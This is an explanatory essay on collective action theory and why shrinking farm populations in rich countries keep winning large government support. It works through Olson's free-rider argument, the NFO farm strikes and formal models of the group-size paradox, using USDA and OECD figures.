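# Collective Action Theory and the Political Strength of Shrinking Farm Lobbies

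## Farmers' numbers, farm support and what counts as political power

Collective action theory is the part of political economy concerned with when people who share an interest will work together for it, and when each will leave the work to the others. Economists and political scientists have used it since the 1960s to explain why some groups win money or protection from governments while others, often far larger, win nothing. Farmers in rich countries are a standard case. In 1900 they were a large share of the population in most of these countries, with Britain the main exception. Today they are a few percent, often less, but governments still transfer large sums to them, partly from taxes and partly by keeping food prices above international prices.

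Theorists disagree about whether farmers should lose political influence as their numbers fall. The economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups tend to stay unorganised, so farmers might lobby better when there are fewer of them. The economist Gary Becker modelled politics as a contest between pressure groups, in which a small group's subsidy costs each taxpayer little. Both views differ from the ordinary expectation that in a democracy a group with fewer votes has less influence.

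### How many farmers there are

The American figures go back furthest. In the table below, the share of workers comes from *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005). The other columns come from the Economic Research Service of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA).

| Year | Workers in agriculture | Population on farms | Number of farms | Average farm |
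|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 41% | 39% | 5.7 million | 146 acres |
| 1930 | 21.5% | 25% | 6.3 million | 151 acres |
| 1945 | 16% | 17% | 5.9 million | 195 acres |
| 1970 | 4% | 5% | 2.9 million | 376 acres |
| 2000–02 | 1.9% | 1% | 2.1 million | 441 acres |

In the first years of the twentieth century, American farmers grew in number but shrank as a share of the population. The farm population peaked in 1916 at 32.5 million people, or 31.9 percent of the country, according to Pardey and Alston's *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box* (2021). The steepest part of the decline came between 1945 and 1970, when the number of farms halved and farming's share of workers fell from one in six to one in twenty-five. By 2017 there were about 4.5 million people on farms, 1.39 percent of the population.

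The share of workers in farming also fell in other rich countries, but at different times. In Britain, agriculture employed only about one worker in ten at the start of the twentieth century, when two fifths of American workers still farmed. The British share was about one in twenty by 1950 and is around one in a hundred today. The share fell later and faster in Japan. Roughly two thirds of Japanese workers farmed around 1900, and nearly half still worked in farming, forestry or fishing in 1950, compared with about 3 percent now. These figures are rounded, and national censuses differ on who counts as a farm worker.

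The USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service, in *Farms and Land in Farms 2025 Summary* (2026), estimated that the United States had 1,865,000 farms in 2025, but that count includes many very small ones. USDA counts as a farm any place that sold, or normally would have sold, at least $1,000 of farm products in the year. It has not raised that threshold since the 1970s, so inflation alone brings some large gardens into the count. In 2025, 48 percent of American farms sold less than $10,000 of farm products.

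Farm households are not poor as a class either, at least in the United States. In 1933, when Congress began modern American price support with the first Agricultural Adjustment Act, farm incomes were low even by Depression standards and there was little other work nearby. Dimitri and colleagues report that by 2002 the average farm household earned nearly $8,000 more than the national average, and 93 percent of farm households had income from outside the farm. Poverty is a good explanation of why the programmes began, but a much weaker one of why they lasted.

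### What governments transfer to them

The broadest estimates of farm support come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries. Its *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2026* (2026) puts total support to agriculture in 56 countries, including 13 emerging economies, at more than $950 billion in 2025, a record and nearly 15 percent above 2023. In 2021–23, when annual support averaged $842 billion, China accounted for 37 percent, the United States for 15, India for 14 and the European Union for 13, according to Seed World's *OECD Urges Countries to Shift Agricultural Subsidies Toward Innovation* (2024).

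Much of the total is not paid directly to farmers. Of the $885 billion a year that the OECD counted for 2023–25, individual producers received $661 billion (Milliyet, *Küresel tarım destekleri geçen yıl 950 milyar doları aşarak rekor kırdı*, 2026). Another $118 billion went on general services such as research, inspection and infrastructure (Libnanews, *Agricultural Support*, 2026). The total also includes aid to people who buy food. Some of what producers receive comes from consumers rather than governments, because tariffs and similar measures raise domestic prices. The OECD estimates the net cost to consumers at $204 billion a year, or 4.4 percent of their spending on farm products, valued at farm-gate prices (Libnanews).

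For rich economies, support as a share of gross farm receipts is the more informative measure. Between 2023 and 2025 it averaged 13 percent in the United Kingdom and 17.4 percent in the European Union, according to FarmingUK's *UK farmers receive less support than EU counterparts, OECD finds* (2026). Spending from public budgets alone looks modest, averaging 0.4 percent of GDP in 2024, generally lower than in 2004, according to the OECD's *Agriculture and primary sectors*.

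Support per farm is easiest to work out for the United States. *Higher Federal Payments Won't Prevent Farm Income Decline* (Good, 2026) reports that in December 2026 USDA forecast direct government payments to farmers of $43.6 billion for the year, against net farm income of $143.6 billion. Dividing the payments by the number of farms in 2025 gives about $23,400 per farm. The same calculation gives roughly $29,000 for 2020, when payments peaked, and $5,700 for 2024, when they hit a ten-year low (all in 2026 dollars). The number of farms fell by only about 6 percent over those years, so the size of the group does not explain the changes in payments. Most of the change came from crop prices, disasters and emergency decisions. Supplemental and disaster aid alone made up $27.1 billion of the 2026 forecast.

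The $43.6 billion is incomplete. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Farm Sector Income Forecast* excludes government loans and crop insurance payouts from direct payments. It also leaves out money that Washington has promised for later. *US farmers won't receive fuel aid until 2027, says farm agency* (Douglas, 2026) reports that President Trump pledged $8 billion in October 2026 to offset high diesel prices, and that farmers can expect to apply from January 2027. The government plans to pay $11.70 an acre, while University of Illinois economists expected higher fuel prices to add about $6 an acre to the cost of growing corn in 2026.

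Because that programme pays by the acre, a grower with 3,000 acres of corn would collect $35,100 and a grower with 300 acres would collect $3,510. The average payment per farm is therefore a poor guide to what a typical farm gets. In *Rapid Growth in Land Concentration*, the USDA Economic Research Service broke down 2002 payments by farm size. The median farm of 1,000 to 10,000 acres received $9,738, the median farm of 150 to 500 acres received $43, and more than half of farms under 150 acres received nothing.

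### Four terms, with one tonne of wheat

Suppose wheat trades at $100 a tonne on the world market, and a government uses a tariff to keep the domestic price at $120.

The higher price is a collective good, a benefit that reaches every member of a group whether or not they helped pay for it. Every wheat grower sells at $120, including any grower who gave nothing to the association that lobbied for the tariff. That grower is free riding, which means enjoying a collective good while leaving its cost to others.

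The protection rate is the percentage by which policy raises producers' receipts above what they would earn at world prices. Here it is 20 percent.

Deadweight loss is the part of a tax's or subsidy's cost that no one receives, because the policy changes what people produce and buy. If wheat sells for $100 a tonne on the world market and farm support raises the domestic price to $120, a grower on poor land who spends $115 to raise a tonne will now grow it. Buyers pay $20 more for that tonne than they would at the world price. The grower keeps $5 of the $20, and the remaining $15 goes on fuel, fertiliser and labour that the country could have saved by importing the wheat.

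The OECD percentages quoted above give support as a share of receipts that already include the support, whereas a protection rate compares support with receipts at world prices. If support is a share *s* of receipts, receipts at world prices are the remaining 1 − *s*, and the protection rate is *s*/(1 − *s*). As a protection rate, the British 13 percent becomes about 15 percent, and the European 17.4 percent becomes about 21 percent.

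### Three meanings of a "small" group

The claim that farmers are powerful because they are few can mean at least three different things, and American figures show how much the three can diverge.

A group can be small because it has few members. This sense matters most for organising, because members can notice who has paid in a group of twenty but not in a group of a million. The United States still has 1.9 million farms, far too many for anyone to notice a missing subscription, so American farmers are not a small group by this standard. The growers of one minor crop in one region might be few enough.

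A group may instead be a small share of voters. This affects both elections and how much a transfer to the group costs everyone else. Suppose the government pays $1,000 to each person living on a farm and divides the bill equally among the rest of the population. At the 1916 farm share of 31.9 percent, each non-farmer would owe about $470. At the 2017 share of 1.39 percent, each would owe about $14, an amount few people would protest. The cost to each non-farmer can fall even if the number of farm residents stays the same, as long as the rest of the population grows.

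Or output may be concentrated in few hands, which is what producer concentration means. A producer with a tenth of the national crop gets a tenth of the gain from any price increase, and may find lobbying worth the money even if all the others free ride. In 2025 the 9.9 percent of American farms with sales of $500,000 or more worked 50.1 percent of the farmland. (Land is only a stand-in for output here, and a bad one for poultry or eggs, where a great deal of production fits on a few acres.)

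Farmland can become more concentrated while the number of farms stays the same. The USDA Economic Research Service illustrates this with four farms of 10 acres each. Two merge into one farm of 20 acres, and another splits into two of 5. There are still four farms and the average is still 10 acres, but the median has dropped to 7.5 and one farm has half the land. Something similar happened in the United States between 1982 and 2002. The number of farms fell by about 4 percent, and the median farm shrank from 122 acres to 95. But the farm size at which half of all farmland is on bigger farms and half on smaller ones rose from 1,620 acres to 2,190.

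### Four measures of power

"Powerful" is as vague as "small". It can mean that farmers are organised, with an association that has the members, staff and money to press a government. It can also refer to how much farmers receive in total, how much each farmer receives, or how high the protection rate is. Here are all four measures for an imaginary country at two dates, with prices held constant.

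| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Members of the farmers' association | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Receipts at world prices | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| Total transfers | $5 billion | $3 billion |
| Transfers per farmer | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Protection rate | 50% | 20% |

Whether this lobby grew stronger depends on which figures in the table are used. Total transfers fell by two fifths, while transfers per farmer tripled. The protection rate fell by more than half because the remaining farmers produce more, so the smaller sum is spread over a larger output. The association lost two thirds of its members, but it now enrols half of all farmers, up from three in ten.

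In real data, total payments and payments per farm do not always diverge. Between 1987 and 2002, total American programme payments fell from $15.0 billion to $6.5 billion and payments per farm fell from about $7,300 to $3,100, both in 2002 dollars, according to Economic Research Service figures from the farm census. These figures are too low because farmers report less to the census than the government pays out. Despite the overall decline, farms of more than 10,000 acres collected slightly more in total in 2002 than in 1987.

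Each measure can also mislead. Transfers per farmer rise when farmers leave and the budget stays the same, even if farmers have won nothing new, although keeping the budget while losing half their members could be called a victory. The protection rate moves with world prices. If the government in the wheat example holds the domestic price at $120 while the world price climbs from $100 to $115, the rate drops from 20 percent to about 4 without any change in policy. A similar effect may explain part of the recent decline in British support, from 18–19 percent of receipts in 2017–21 to 12–14 percent in 2022–25. According to FarmingUK, the OECD attributes some of the movement to changes in price support for livestock products, mainly beef and poultry. Totals in money are even more misleading over long periods. The OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2025* (2025) described support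 as high but shrinking relative to the sector. A year later, support was growing both in total and relative to the sector, from 17.6 percent of the value of production in 2023 to 19.1 percent in 2025.

Unlike the other three, being organised is a means of getting transfers, not an amount of them. Organised groups often fail to get them, and unorganised groups sometimes succeed when a party courts their votes or a drought wins them sympathy. No figure for transfers therefore measures what the lobby itself achieved, which would require an estimate of what farmers would have received without it.

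Did farmers in rich countries keep their transfers because their numbers fell, or for reasons that had little to do with numbers? And could people whose jobs AI systems take over obtain lasting transfers the same way? Unlike farmers, they would be a growing group, spread across many occupations, with no crop whose price a government could support.

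## Olson's argument that large groups fail to organise

The best-known argument that small groups have a political advantage comes from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Many scholars of pressure groups at the time assumed that people who share an interest will band together to pursue it, much as one person pursues a private interest. Olson argued that this is true of some small groups but not of large ones, even when every member wants the same thing and knows it.

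### Why a shared interest is not enough

Olson pointed out that almost any aim a group holds in common is a collective good, as a wheat tariff is for wheat growers. The growers share an interest in getting the tariff, but each would rather the others paid for the campaign.

Olson then assumed that each grower weighs their own gains against their own costs, and that one grower's dues are too small a part of the association's budget to affect whether the tariff passes. On those assumptions, a grower who pays dues loses the money and gains nothing they would not have had anyway. Every grower is in this position, so none pays, although all would be better off if all paid. Convincing growers that the tariff is good for them does not help, because Olson already assumed that they agree completely. He did so deliberately, since disagreement would only make organising harder.

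Olson modelled his argument on competitive markets. Wheat growers as a group would often earn more if they all grew less and the price rose. But no single harvest moves the price, so each grower plants as much as is profitable, and the price falls. Economists had long accepted this account of markets, and Olson saw no reason for the same growers to behave differently when an association asked them for money.

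Olson rejected the objection that growers would keep paying for fear that one member's exit would lead others to quit and the association to collapse. If growers reasoned this way, he argued, they would also avoid flooding the market, and they do not. One missing subscription adds so little to anyone else's bill that the others have no reason to react. He also noted that no major state in modern history has managed to live on voluntary contributions, even though governments can appeal to patriotism and provide things everyone needs, such as police and courts.

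### When one member will pay for everyone

Whether anyone pays depends on how much of the gain reaches a single member. Suppose the group's total gain is *V*, the cost of getting it is *C*, and one member's fraction of the gain is *F*. That member receives *F* × *V*, and would rather pay the whole cost than go without if *F* × *V* is greater than *C*, or equivalently if *F* is greater than *C*/*V*.

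Suppose a campaign costs $1 million and raises a group's income by $50 million. *C*/*V* is then 2 percent, so any member with more than 2 percent of the gain would pay for the campaign alone.

| Group | Largest member's share | That member's gain | Pays $1 million alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 equal producers | 10% | $5 million | Yes |
| 100 equal producers | 1% | $500,000 | No |
| 40,000 equal producers | 0.0025% | $1,250 | No |
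| 40,000 producers, one with 10% | 10% | $5 million | Yes |

In the last group, the large producer spends $1 million and receives $5 million, a gain of $4 million. The other 39,999 producers pay nothing and share $45 million, about $1,125 each. This group has as many producers as the one in the row above, and its campaign goes ahead only because one producer is large.

A group that gets some of a collective good may still get far too little. Let *T* stand for the amount of it, say the number of dollars that policy adds to the price of a tonne of wheat. A member acting alone will keep buying more until

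*F* × d*V*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*

where d*V*/d*T* is what the group gains from a little more of the good and d*C*/d*T* is what that little more costs. The group as a whole would do best to carry on until d*V*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*. A member who keeps a tenth of the gain stops while another dollar of lobbying would still bring the group ten.

For example, suppose growers sell 10 million tonnes, so each extra dollar per tonne is worth $10 million to them. Politicians resist larger increases more, so lobbying for an increase of *T* dollars a tonne costs *T*²/2 million dollars. The group would do best with an increase of $10 a tonne, which costs $50 million and brings in $100 million. A grower with a tenth of the crop would stop at $1 a tonne, spending $500,000 to gain $1 million. A second dollar would cost that grower another $1.5 million and bring in only $1 million more, although the growers together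 would gain $10 million from it.

If there were 40,000 equal growers, each would be willing to spend about three cents, which is too little to lobby with. Olson stressed that the first unit of a collective good is usually the most expensive, because someone has to set up an organisation before it can win anything, and these starting costs rise with the number of people to organise. He argued that this is why a very large group tends to get none of the good, while a small group gets some, but too little.

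Olson found one way for a group to provide the best amount of a collective good voluntarily, which is for members to split each extra dollar of cost in the same proportions as the extra gain. A grower with a tenth of the crop would then pay a tenth of the bill, and would want the campaign to continue for exactly as long as the group would. A compulsory levy on each tonne has this effect, but voluntary dues seldom do, since any member can stop paying.

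### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson sorted groups that lobby into three types. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough to pay for the collective good alone. The ten equal producers form such a group, and so do the 40,000 with one giant among them. Payment is likely but not certain, because each of the ten would prefer that another paid, and they could all hold out. Olson thought they were unlikely to hold out for ever, which is a reasonable guess, though he did not prove it.

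Olson called the outcome indeterminate in an intermediate group, where no member would pay the full cost alone but the group is small enough for members to notice when someone stops contributing. If the hundred producers split the $1 million, each pays $10,000, and if one drops out, the others owe about $101 more each. They may threaten to quit as well, and the defaulter may reconsider.

A latent group is so large that nobody notices a missing contribution. If 40,000 equal producers each paid $25, one defaulter would add a sixteenth of a cent to everyone else's bill. Olson held that such a group will get no collective good without compulsion or a selective incentive, meaning a reward or penalty that depends on whether a person contributes.

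Olson gave no number at which a group becomes latent, and it is hard to see how he could have. He relied on the factual claim that the things large groups want cost more than any one member's share of the gain. He did not call every group that fails to organise latent, which would have made the theory true by definition. Later theorists have disputed how far provision falls as a group grows.

In groups with unequal members Olson found what he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Once the largest member has bought as much as it wants, the smaller members already have more than they would have bought for themselves, and they add nothing. In the example above, the big producer pays the entire cost of the campaign for a tenth of the gain. Threatening to stop would not help much, because the big producer would lose $4 million a year by carrying out the threat and each small one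 only $1,125. Olson expected the same lopsided sharing in military alliances. He also noted that in the National Association of Manufacturers about 5 percent of the members contributed about half the money. (He regretted the moral ring of "exploitation" and drew no moral conclusion from it.)

Some of Olson's evidence about small groups was weaker than his theoretical argument. In one large bank, subgroups that took action had 6.5 members on average, against 14 for those that did not. But committees work on company time, so we can infer little from their size about who will pay for a lobby.

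The evidence about large groups is better. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, a dictionary entry that restates the theory, observed that there is no major country where most consumers belong to an organisation working mainly for consumers, and that the unemployed are not organised anywhere. Both cases fit the theory, but the consumer case also has a simpler explanation, which is that a few extra dollars a year for sugar are not worth anyone's attention. That explanation fits the unemployed less well, since each of them has a great deal at stake.

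### Where Olson placed farmers

In 1965 Olson classed farmers as a large, latent group, along with workers and the professions, and added that almost any subdivision of agriculture has thousands of members. He therefore did not explain farm support by the small number of farmers. He thought business had the advantage of small groups. For example, 153 of the 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry had fewer than 20 members.

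Olson was struck by how little American farmers had organised. They were the largest group in the country throughout its early history, but they had no lasting lobby until after the Civil War. The Grange, a farmers' society founded in 1867, spread quickly across the plains but was insignificant by the 1880s. The Farmers' Alliances, the Agricultural Wheel, the Brothers of Freedom and several others each lasted only a few years. The Farmers Union, which started in Texas in 1902, lost its early southern membership after the First World War and nearly collapsed. Olson attributed the survival of the organisations that lasted to selective incentives.

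By Olson's reasoning, the fall in the number of farms since then should have made little difference on its own. If a single campaign had won all the direct payments that USDA forecast for 2026, an average farm's share would have been about $23,400, and it would have paid for the campaign alone only if the campaign cost less than that. Divided among the 6.3 million farms of 1930, the same total would have been about $6,900 each. A national lobby costs far more than either amount. For Olson's condition to hold, some farms would need a large share of the gain. Their shares depend on how production is divided within each crop and hardly at all on how many farmers the country has.

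### The farm strikes of the 1960s

The National Farmers Organization (NFO), founded in 1955 and based in Corning, Iowa, tried to recruit farmers without selling them insurance and other services, unlike its rivals. In 1957 it turned from lobbying to collective bargaining. Its members would keep their products off the market, in what it called holding actions, until processors signed contracts at better prices. Olson wrote that these strikes had so far failed, as his theory led him to expect. If the NFO ever kept prices up this way without violence or other selective incentives, he wrote, that would tend to refute the theory.

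Olson's reasoning about markets shows why large groups of producers struggle to restrict output. Leaving production costs aside, a producer gains from cutting its output only if its share of the market is at least as large as the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises 1 percent. If the elasticity is a quarter, a producer needs at least a quarter of the market. With a thousand equal producers, the elasticity would have to be a thousandth or less for any of them to gain.

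A strike also needs more support than a lobby does. Olson called a tariff or a tax cut an inclusive collective good, because one more beneficiary takes little or nothing from the rest. A lobby can therefore succeed even if many beneficiaries don't contribute. He called a price that producers raise by withholding output an exclusive collective good, because whatever an outsider sells at the higher price reduces the strikers' sales. An agreement to withhold output therefore usually needs nearly every producer to join. This makes a failed farm strike weaker evidence about farm lobbying than Olson's remark suggests, since farmers might be too divided to hold back their hogs but still united enough to pay for a lobbying office in Washington.

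The NFO tried several holding actions. Its first all-out action ran from 28 August to 2 October 1962 and covered hogs, cattle, sheep, corn and soybeans, according to Lancaster Farming (1978). The second, in livestock, ran from 20 August to 1 October 1964 and reached 23 states. Five days into the 1964 action, a Minnesota newspaper headline reported fewer shipments and higher prices, according to the bibliography of the Minnesota Historical Society's *NFO Holding Actions in Minnesota*. If that was right, the higher prices made selling more tempting for everyone else. Farmers must also eventually sell the livestock they hold back.

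In March 1967 the National Farmers Organization (1967) turned to milk, advising members in 25 states to hold out for 2 cents more a quart when farmers in most areas were getting 8 to 10 cents. A farmer paid 9 cents who dumped every quart for 15 days would have needed the extra 2 cents for about 67 days to recover the loss. If the rise had lasted a year, dairy farmers as a group would have come out well ahead. A neighbour who kept shipping would have gained even more, by collecting the same 2 cents without losing any income.

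The action ended after 15 days, when the federal government brought an antitrust suit and a court issued a restraining order, according to Iowa State University Library's *NFO Holding Actions*. It is therefore a poor test of whether farmers would have returned to the market on their own. Oren Lee Staley, the organisation's president, claimed many victories for the action in the NFO Reporter (1967). The first he listed was making the public aware of a serious problem in agriculture, a lesser gain than 2 cents a quart.

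The strikes also involved the coercion that Olson had ruled out. During the 1964 action, NFO supporters blocked a Minnesota highway to turn back cattle trucks, and people on both sides reported shots, cut fences and fires. Someone flattened the tyres of strikebreaking trucks. Iowa State University Library also lists an interview in which an Iowan describes how the NFO used iron in the fields to enforce a corn holding action, presumably to wreck harvesting machines. Despite this pressure, the NFO did not win lasting control over prices, and in the 1970s it moved towards marketing its members' products.

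Earlier strikes had a more mixed record. About 1,500 farmers blocked the roads into Sioux City, Iowa, for almost a month in 1932, according to Iowa State University Library's *How Did They Do It?* In Wisconsin in 1933, dairy farmers struck three times, and each time larger farm groups called off their own strikes early and left the dairy farmers to continue alone. But the National Milk Producers Federation's *NMPF 2015 Centennial Booklet* (2015) reports that some milk strikes by early bargaining cooperatives raised prices, while others failed. These cooperatives bargained with urban milk dealers. Farmers who supply one city are far fewer than all the dairy farmers in 25 states, so Olson could have explained some of these successes by group size. He could also have asked how much force the strikers used, which is unclear from the booklet's brief account.

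### Why anyone took part

Failed strikes support Olson's prediction about prices, but his theory has trouble explaining why farmers took part in them. If one farmer's milk makes no difference to the price, no farmer had a financial reason to pour it on the ground, yet some did. In 1964, two NFO members died in Wisconsin when a cattle truck ran over them as they tried to stop it from entering a stockyard. Private gain does not easily explain what they did.

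Olson argued that guilt, self-respect and the good opinion of friends can also work as selective incentives, because they affect some people and not others. He declined to use moral motives in any of his own explanations, partly because nobody can prove why a person acted. If a feeling of duty counts as a reward, the theory can explain any protest but can't predict one. He accepted that his theory was of little use for explaining philanthropic lobbies or people who work for lost causes, and suggested turning to psychology for such movements.

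A more modest claim still holds, that people will do small things for a cause much more readily than they will make large sacrifices. Olson used this to explain why millions of people who never give a party time or money still vote. The American Agriculture Movement, started by Colorado farmers in 1977, called on farmers to stop buying and selling. About 5,000 came to a rally in Lincoln, Nebraska, but relatively few refused to plant. Members then drove their tractors to Washington and won a promise that a federal farm lender would halt foreclosures.

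Farm workers are a harder case for Olson's theory. He listed migrant farm labourers among the "forgotten" groups that had urgent common interests and no lobby. In September 1965, the year the book came out, Filipino and Mexican American grape pickers went on strike around Delano, California. The strike lasted nearly five years, involved more than 10,000 people and ended in a collective bargaining agreement with the growers. Olson could point out that the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, sponsored one of the unions involved, and that a boycott takes very little effort from each shopper. Neither point explains why poor workers stayed on strike for years when the outcome was uncertain.

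The assumption that nobody notices a missing contribution is also weaker in the countryside than in a model. Olson remarked that farmers usually admire the neighbour who sells most, although that neighbour does most to push the price down. The NFO tried to reverse this in the strike districts. Supporters put signs on their farms and staffed checkpoints on the main roads, so other people could see when a farmer shipped cattle. Olson allowed for this kind of visibility in what he called a federal group, a large organisation made up of many small ones whose members know each other. Iowa State University Library notes that the Farmers' Holiday Association, the group behind the withholding campaigns of 1932, had some success in preventing evictions through foreclosure. Visibility may help explain this too, because a foreclosure happens in one place and the neighbours can see who turns up to stop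 it.

Olson's theory also leaves out repeated dealings in a large group, because he assumed that members do not react to one another. Suppose instead that the 40,000 equal producers each pay $25 and receive $1,250 every year, and agree to abandon the campaign for good as soon as anyone fails to pay. A member who skipped the $25 would then lose a net $1,225 in every later year, so everyone has a reason to pay, whatever the group's size.

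The threat is hard to believe because somebody has to detect the missing $25, and then 39,999 people have to give up $1,225 a year each to punish one defaulter. Olson considered a similar scheme, in which a large organisation drops the collective good unless every member pledges to contribute. He objected that any member could then hold out for a bribe, and with so many members, somebody would. If the group tolerates a few defaulters to avoid this, one member's payment again almost never decides whether the campaign continues, and the reason to pay disappears. The threat is more believable among twenty farmers in one township, who will deal with each other for decades and can see whose truck is on the road.

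## When larger groups do better: the group-size paradox

Olson wrote that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests", a claim economists call the group-size paradox. Free riding alone does not establish this claim. It explains why each member of a large group gives less than a member of a small one, but the large group also has more members. A thousand growers who give $5 each outspend ten who give $400 each.

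### Goods that cost the same however many share them

In 1974 the political scientist John Chamberlin argued that Olson's conclusion holds for a benefit that members must divide among themselves, but reverses for one that every member can enjoy in full. The sociologists Oliver and Marwell also treated this distinction as the key issue in the dispute in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988). A good has what they call jointness of supply when it costs the same however many people share it. For example, a radio campaign for wheat costs the same whether it helps 1,000 growers or 40,000.

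Suppose each member of a group has $100 and contributes to a collective good until the group's total spending on it equals what that member has left for private use. A person alone would contribute $50, while each member of a group of *n* people would contribute 100/(*n* + 1) dollars.

| Members | Each gives | Group total | Best total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 10 | $9.09 | $91 | $500 |
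| 100 | $0.99 | $99 | $5,000 |
| 40,000 | a quarter of a cent | $100 | $2 million |

As this group grows, it provides more of the good, as Chamberlin said, but falls further short of the best amount, as Olson said. The total rises because members cut their contributions by only 50 cents for each extra dollar that others give. Chamberlin called a collective good "normal" when members cut back by less than others add.

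Lobbying for profit may not work like this. A grower who lobbies only to earn more money stops when another dollar of lobbying brings back less than a dollar, however much the other growers have given. In the earlier tariff example, a grower selling a million tonnes stopped at an increase of $1 a tonne. If ninety more growers of the same size joined the industry and lobbying cost no more than before, each of them would also want to stop at $1, so the group would be no better or worse at lobbying.

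Even a little rivalry, meaning that each extra member reduces what the others get, can undo the advantage of numbers. If, in the group whose members have $100 each, every doubling of membership reduces each member's benefit from a given total by about 7 percent, the benefit per member peaks in a group of nine. With 40,000 members, it is lower than one person could have provided alone.

When members are unequal, a larger group is also more likely to include someone rich or keen enough to start a campaign. If one grower in a thousand could profitably pay for a campaign alone, a random group of 100 growers has about a 10 percent chance of including such a person, and a group of 10,000 is almost certain to. Olson called such groups privileged, but here a larger group is more likely to be one. This assumes that the campaign costs the same for both groups, but a tariff that enriches 10,000 growers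 will probably meet more resistance than one that enriches 100.

### A contest between two groups

Most of this early work looked at one group at a time. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled competing groups whose members find each additional unit of effort harder than the last.

Two groups with *n*₁ and *n*₂ members compete for a prize. Each member chooses an effort *a*, which may be money or time, at a personal cost of *a*^*k*/*k*. A group's chance of winning, *p*, is its share of the total effort *A*. If it wins, each member receives *w*. Members take everyone else's effort as given when choosing their own, so they free ride, as Olson expected.

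One more unit of effort raises group 1's chance of winning by (1 − *p*₁)/*A*, which equals *p*₂/*A* because there are only two groups. It costs the member *a*₁^(*k*−1). Members stop when the gain equals the cost:

*a*₁^(*k*−1) = *p*₂*w*₁/*A*  and  *a*₂^(*k*−1) = *p*₁*w*₂/*A*

Each member's effort is also the group's total divided by its membership, so *a*₁ = *p*₁*A*/*n*₁ and *a*₂ = *p*₂*A*/*n*₂. Dividing the first condition by the second and substituting these values gives

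(*p*₁/*p*₂)^*k* = (*n*₁/*n*₂)^(*k*−1) × (*w*₁/*w*₂)

If each group would divide a prize of the same total value among its members, *w*₁/*w*₂ = *n*₂/*n*₁, and the odds of group 1 beating group 2 are (*n*₁/*n*₂)^((*k*−2)/*k*). If every member would enjoy the whole prize, *w*₁ = *w*₂, and the odds are (*n*₁/*n*₂)^((*k*−1)/*k*).

The next table gives the small group's chance against a rival 49 times its size, the ratio farmers would face if they were 2 percent of the population and everyone else opposed them.

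| *k* | Members divide the prize | Every member enjoys the whole prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 79% | 21% |
| 2 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 21% | 7% |

When members divide the prize, the result depends on how strongly they react to a smaller stake. If a group doubles in size, each member's stake halves. If the rest of the contest stayed the same, members would halve their effort at *k* = 2, leaving the group's total unchanged. At *k* = 1.5 they would cut their effort to a quarter, so the total would halve. At *k* = 3 they would cut it by only 29 percent, so the total would rise by 41 percent.

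Small groups therefore have the advantage when members divide the prize and *k* is below 2. Esteban and Ray found that when *k* is above 2, larger groups are more likely to win whatever the prize. They found this both when they compared groups of different sizes in one contest and when they let one group grow and its rivals respond. The second comparison fits farmers better because their numbers changed over time.

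They thought the result fitted everyday politics better than Olson's. Rulers have long tried to divide their opponents, which would be a mistake if small groups were always more effective. And if small groups had an advantage in fights over a fixed welfare budget, the very poorest should form their own lobby to exclude everyone slightly better off, yet most interest groups appeal to some broad characteristic. These observations don't test the model, and growers who lobby for a single crop are a counterexample to the second.

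### Lobbying with money and with time

The value of *k* measures how quickly the burden of effort grows as one person does more. At *k* = 1, each unit is as burdensome as the last, so 49 units from one person impose the same total burden as one unit from each of 49 people. At *k* = 3, the one person's 49 units impose 2,401 times the total burden of the same work split among 49 people, so it is better to spread the work.

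When members contribute money, *k* can be close to 1. If a lobby can borrow all it wants at a constant interest rate, its millionth dollar costs no more than its first. Esteban and Ray doubted that lenders would offer such terms, especially to people who plan to spend the loan on politics. Once members have to pay out of their own income, each further dollar takes something they value more. This matters little for small sums, because a farm household that pays $100 in dues hardly feels the last dollar more than the first.

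Giving time becomes a burden much sooner than giving money, because the day has only 24 hours. A farmer can easily attend a meeting on a winter evening, but may lose part of the crop by spending a third week away from the farm at planting time. A lobby that depends on rallies, roadblocks and visits to legislators thus has a higher *k* than one that hires a lobbyist, and benefits more from having many members.

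Esteban and Ray expected poor people to lobby with time rather than money more often than rich people, and to have more trouble borrowing. They therefore predicted that fights over job training or welfare would draw in large groups, while tariffs and tax cuts would attract small, well-financed ones. American farmers looked more like the large groups in the 1930s, when they had little cash and blocked roads, but they now look more like the well-financed ones, since their average household income is above the national average.

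### Tariffs, budgets and fewer farmers

Many farm programmes combine benefits that shrink per head as the group grows, such as a fixed budget, with benefits that don't. Esteban and Ray gave a tariff as an example of the second kind, since a 10 percent tariff helps each producer as much whether there are a hundred producers or a thousand. They found that when *k* is below 2, a larger group still does better if the benefits that don't shrink make up a share of at least 2 − *k* of what each member receives.

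For example, let *k* be 1.5, so that the required share is half. Suppose a programme raises each grower's income by $500 through higher prices and divides $10 million equally among all growers. With 10,000 growers, each gets $1,000 from the budget. The price gain is only a third of the benefit, so losing some members would make the group more effective. With 40,000 growers, each gets $250 from the budget. Two thirds of the benefit then comes from prices, so losing members would weaken the group. The turning point is 20,000 growers.

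The example assumes that growers stay the same size, but real farms grew. When one farmer buys out another, the land usually stays in production, and the buyer collects the tariff gain on both farms' crops. If the number of farmers halves while the industry's output stays constant, each remaining farmer's gain from a tariff doubles on average, as it would with a fixed budget, so the model can treat the tariff as a divided prize. Whether consolidation makes the lobby stronger depends on *k*, and a lobby that runs on modest dues probably has a low *k*.

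A larger group can win more often and still leave its members worse off than those of a smaller group. Suppose 1,000 people compete with 49,000 for $100 million that the winners would divide, with *k* = 3. The small group wins only 21 percent of the time, but its members would get $100,000 each, so each can expect about $21,500. Members of the large group win 79 percent of the time and can expect about $1,600 each. Esteban and Ray proved that members of the smaller group generally do better when the winners divide the prize, while members of the larger group do better when every winner enjoys the prize in full.

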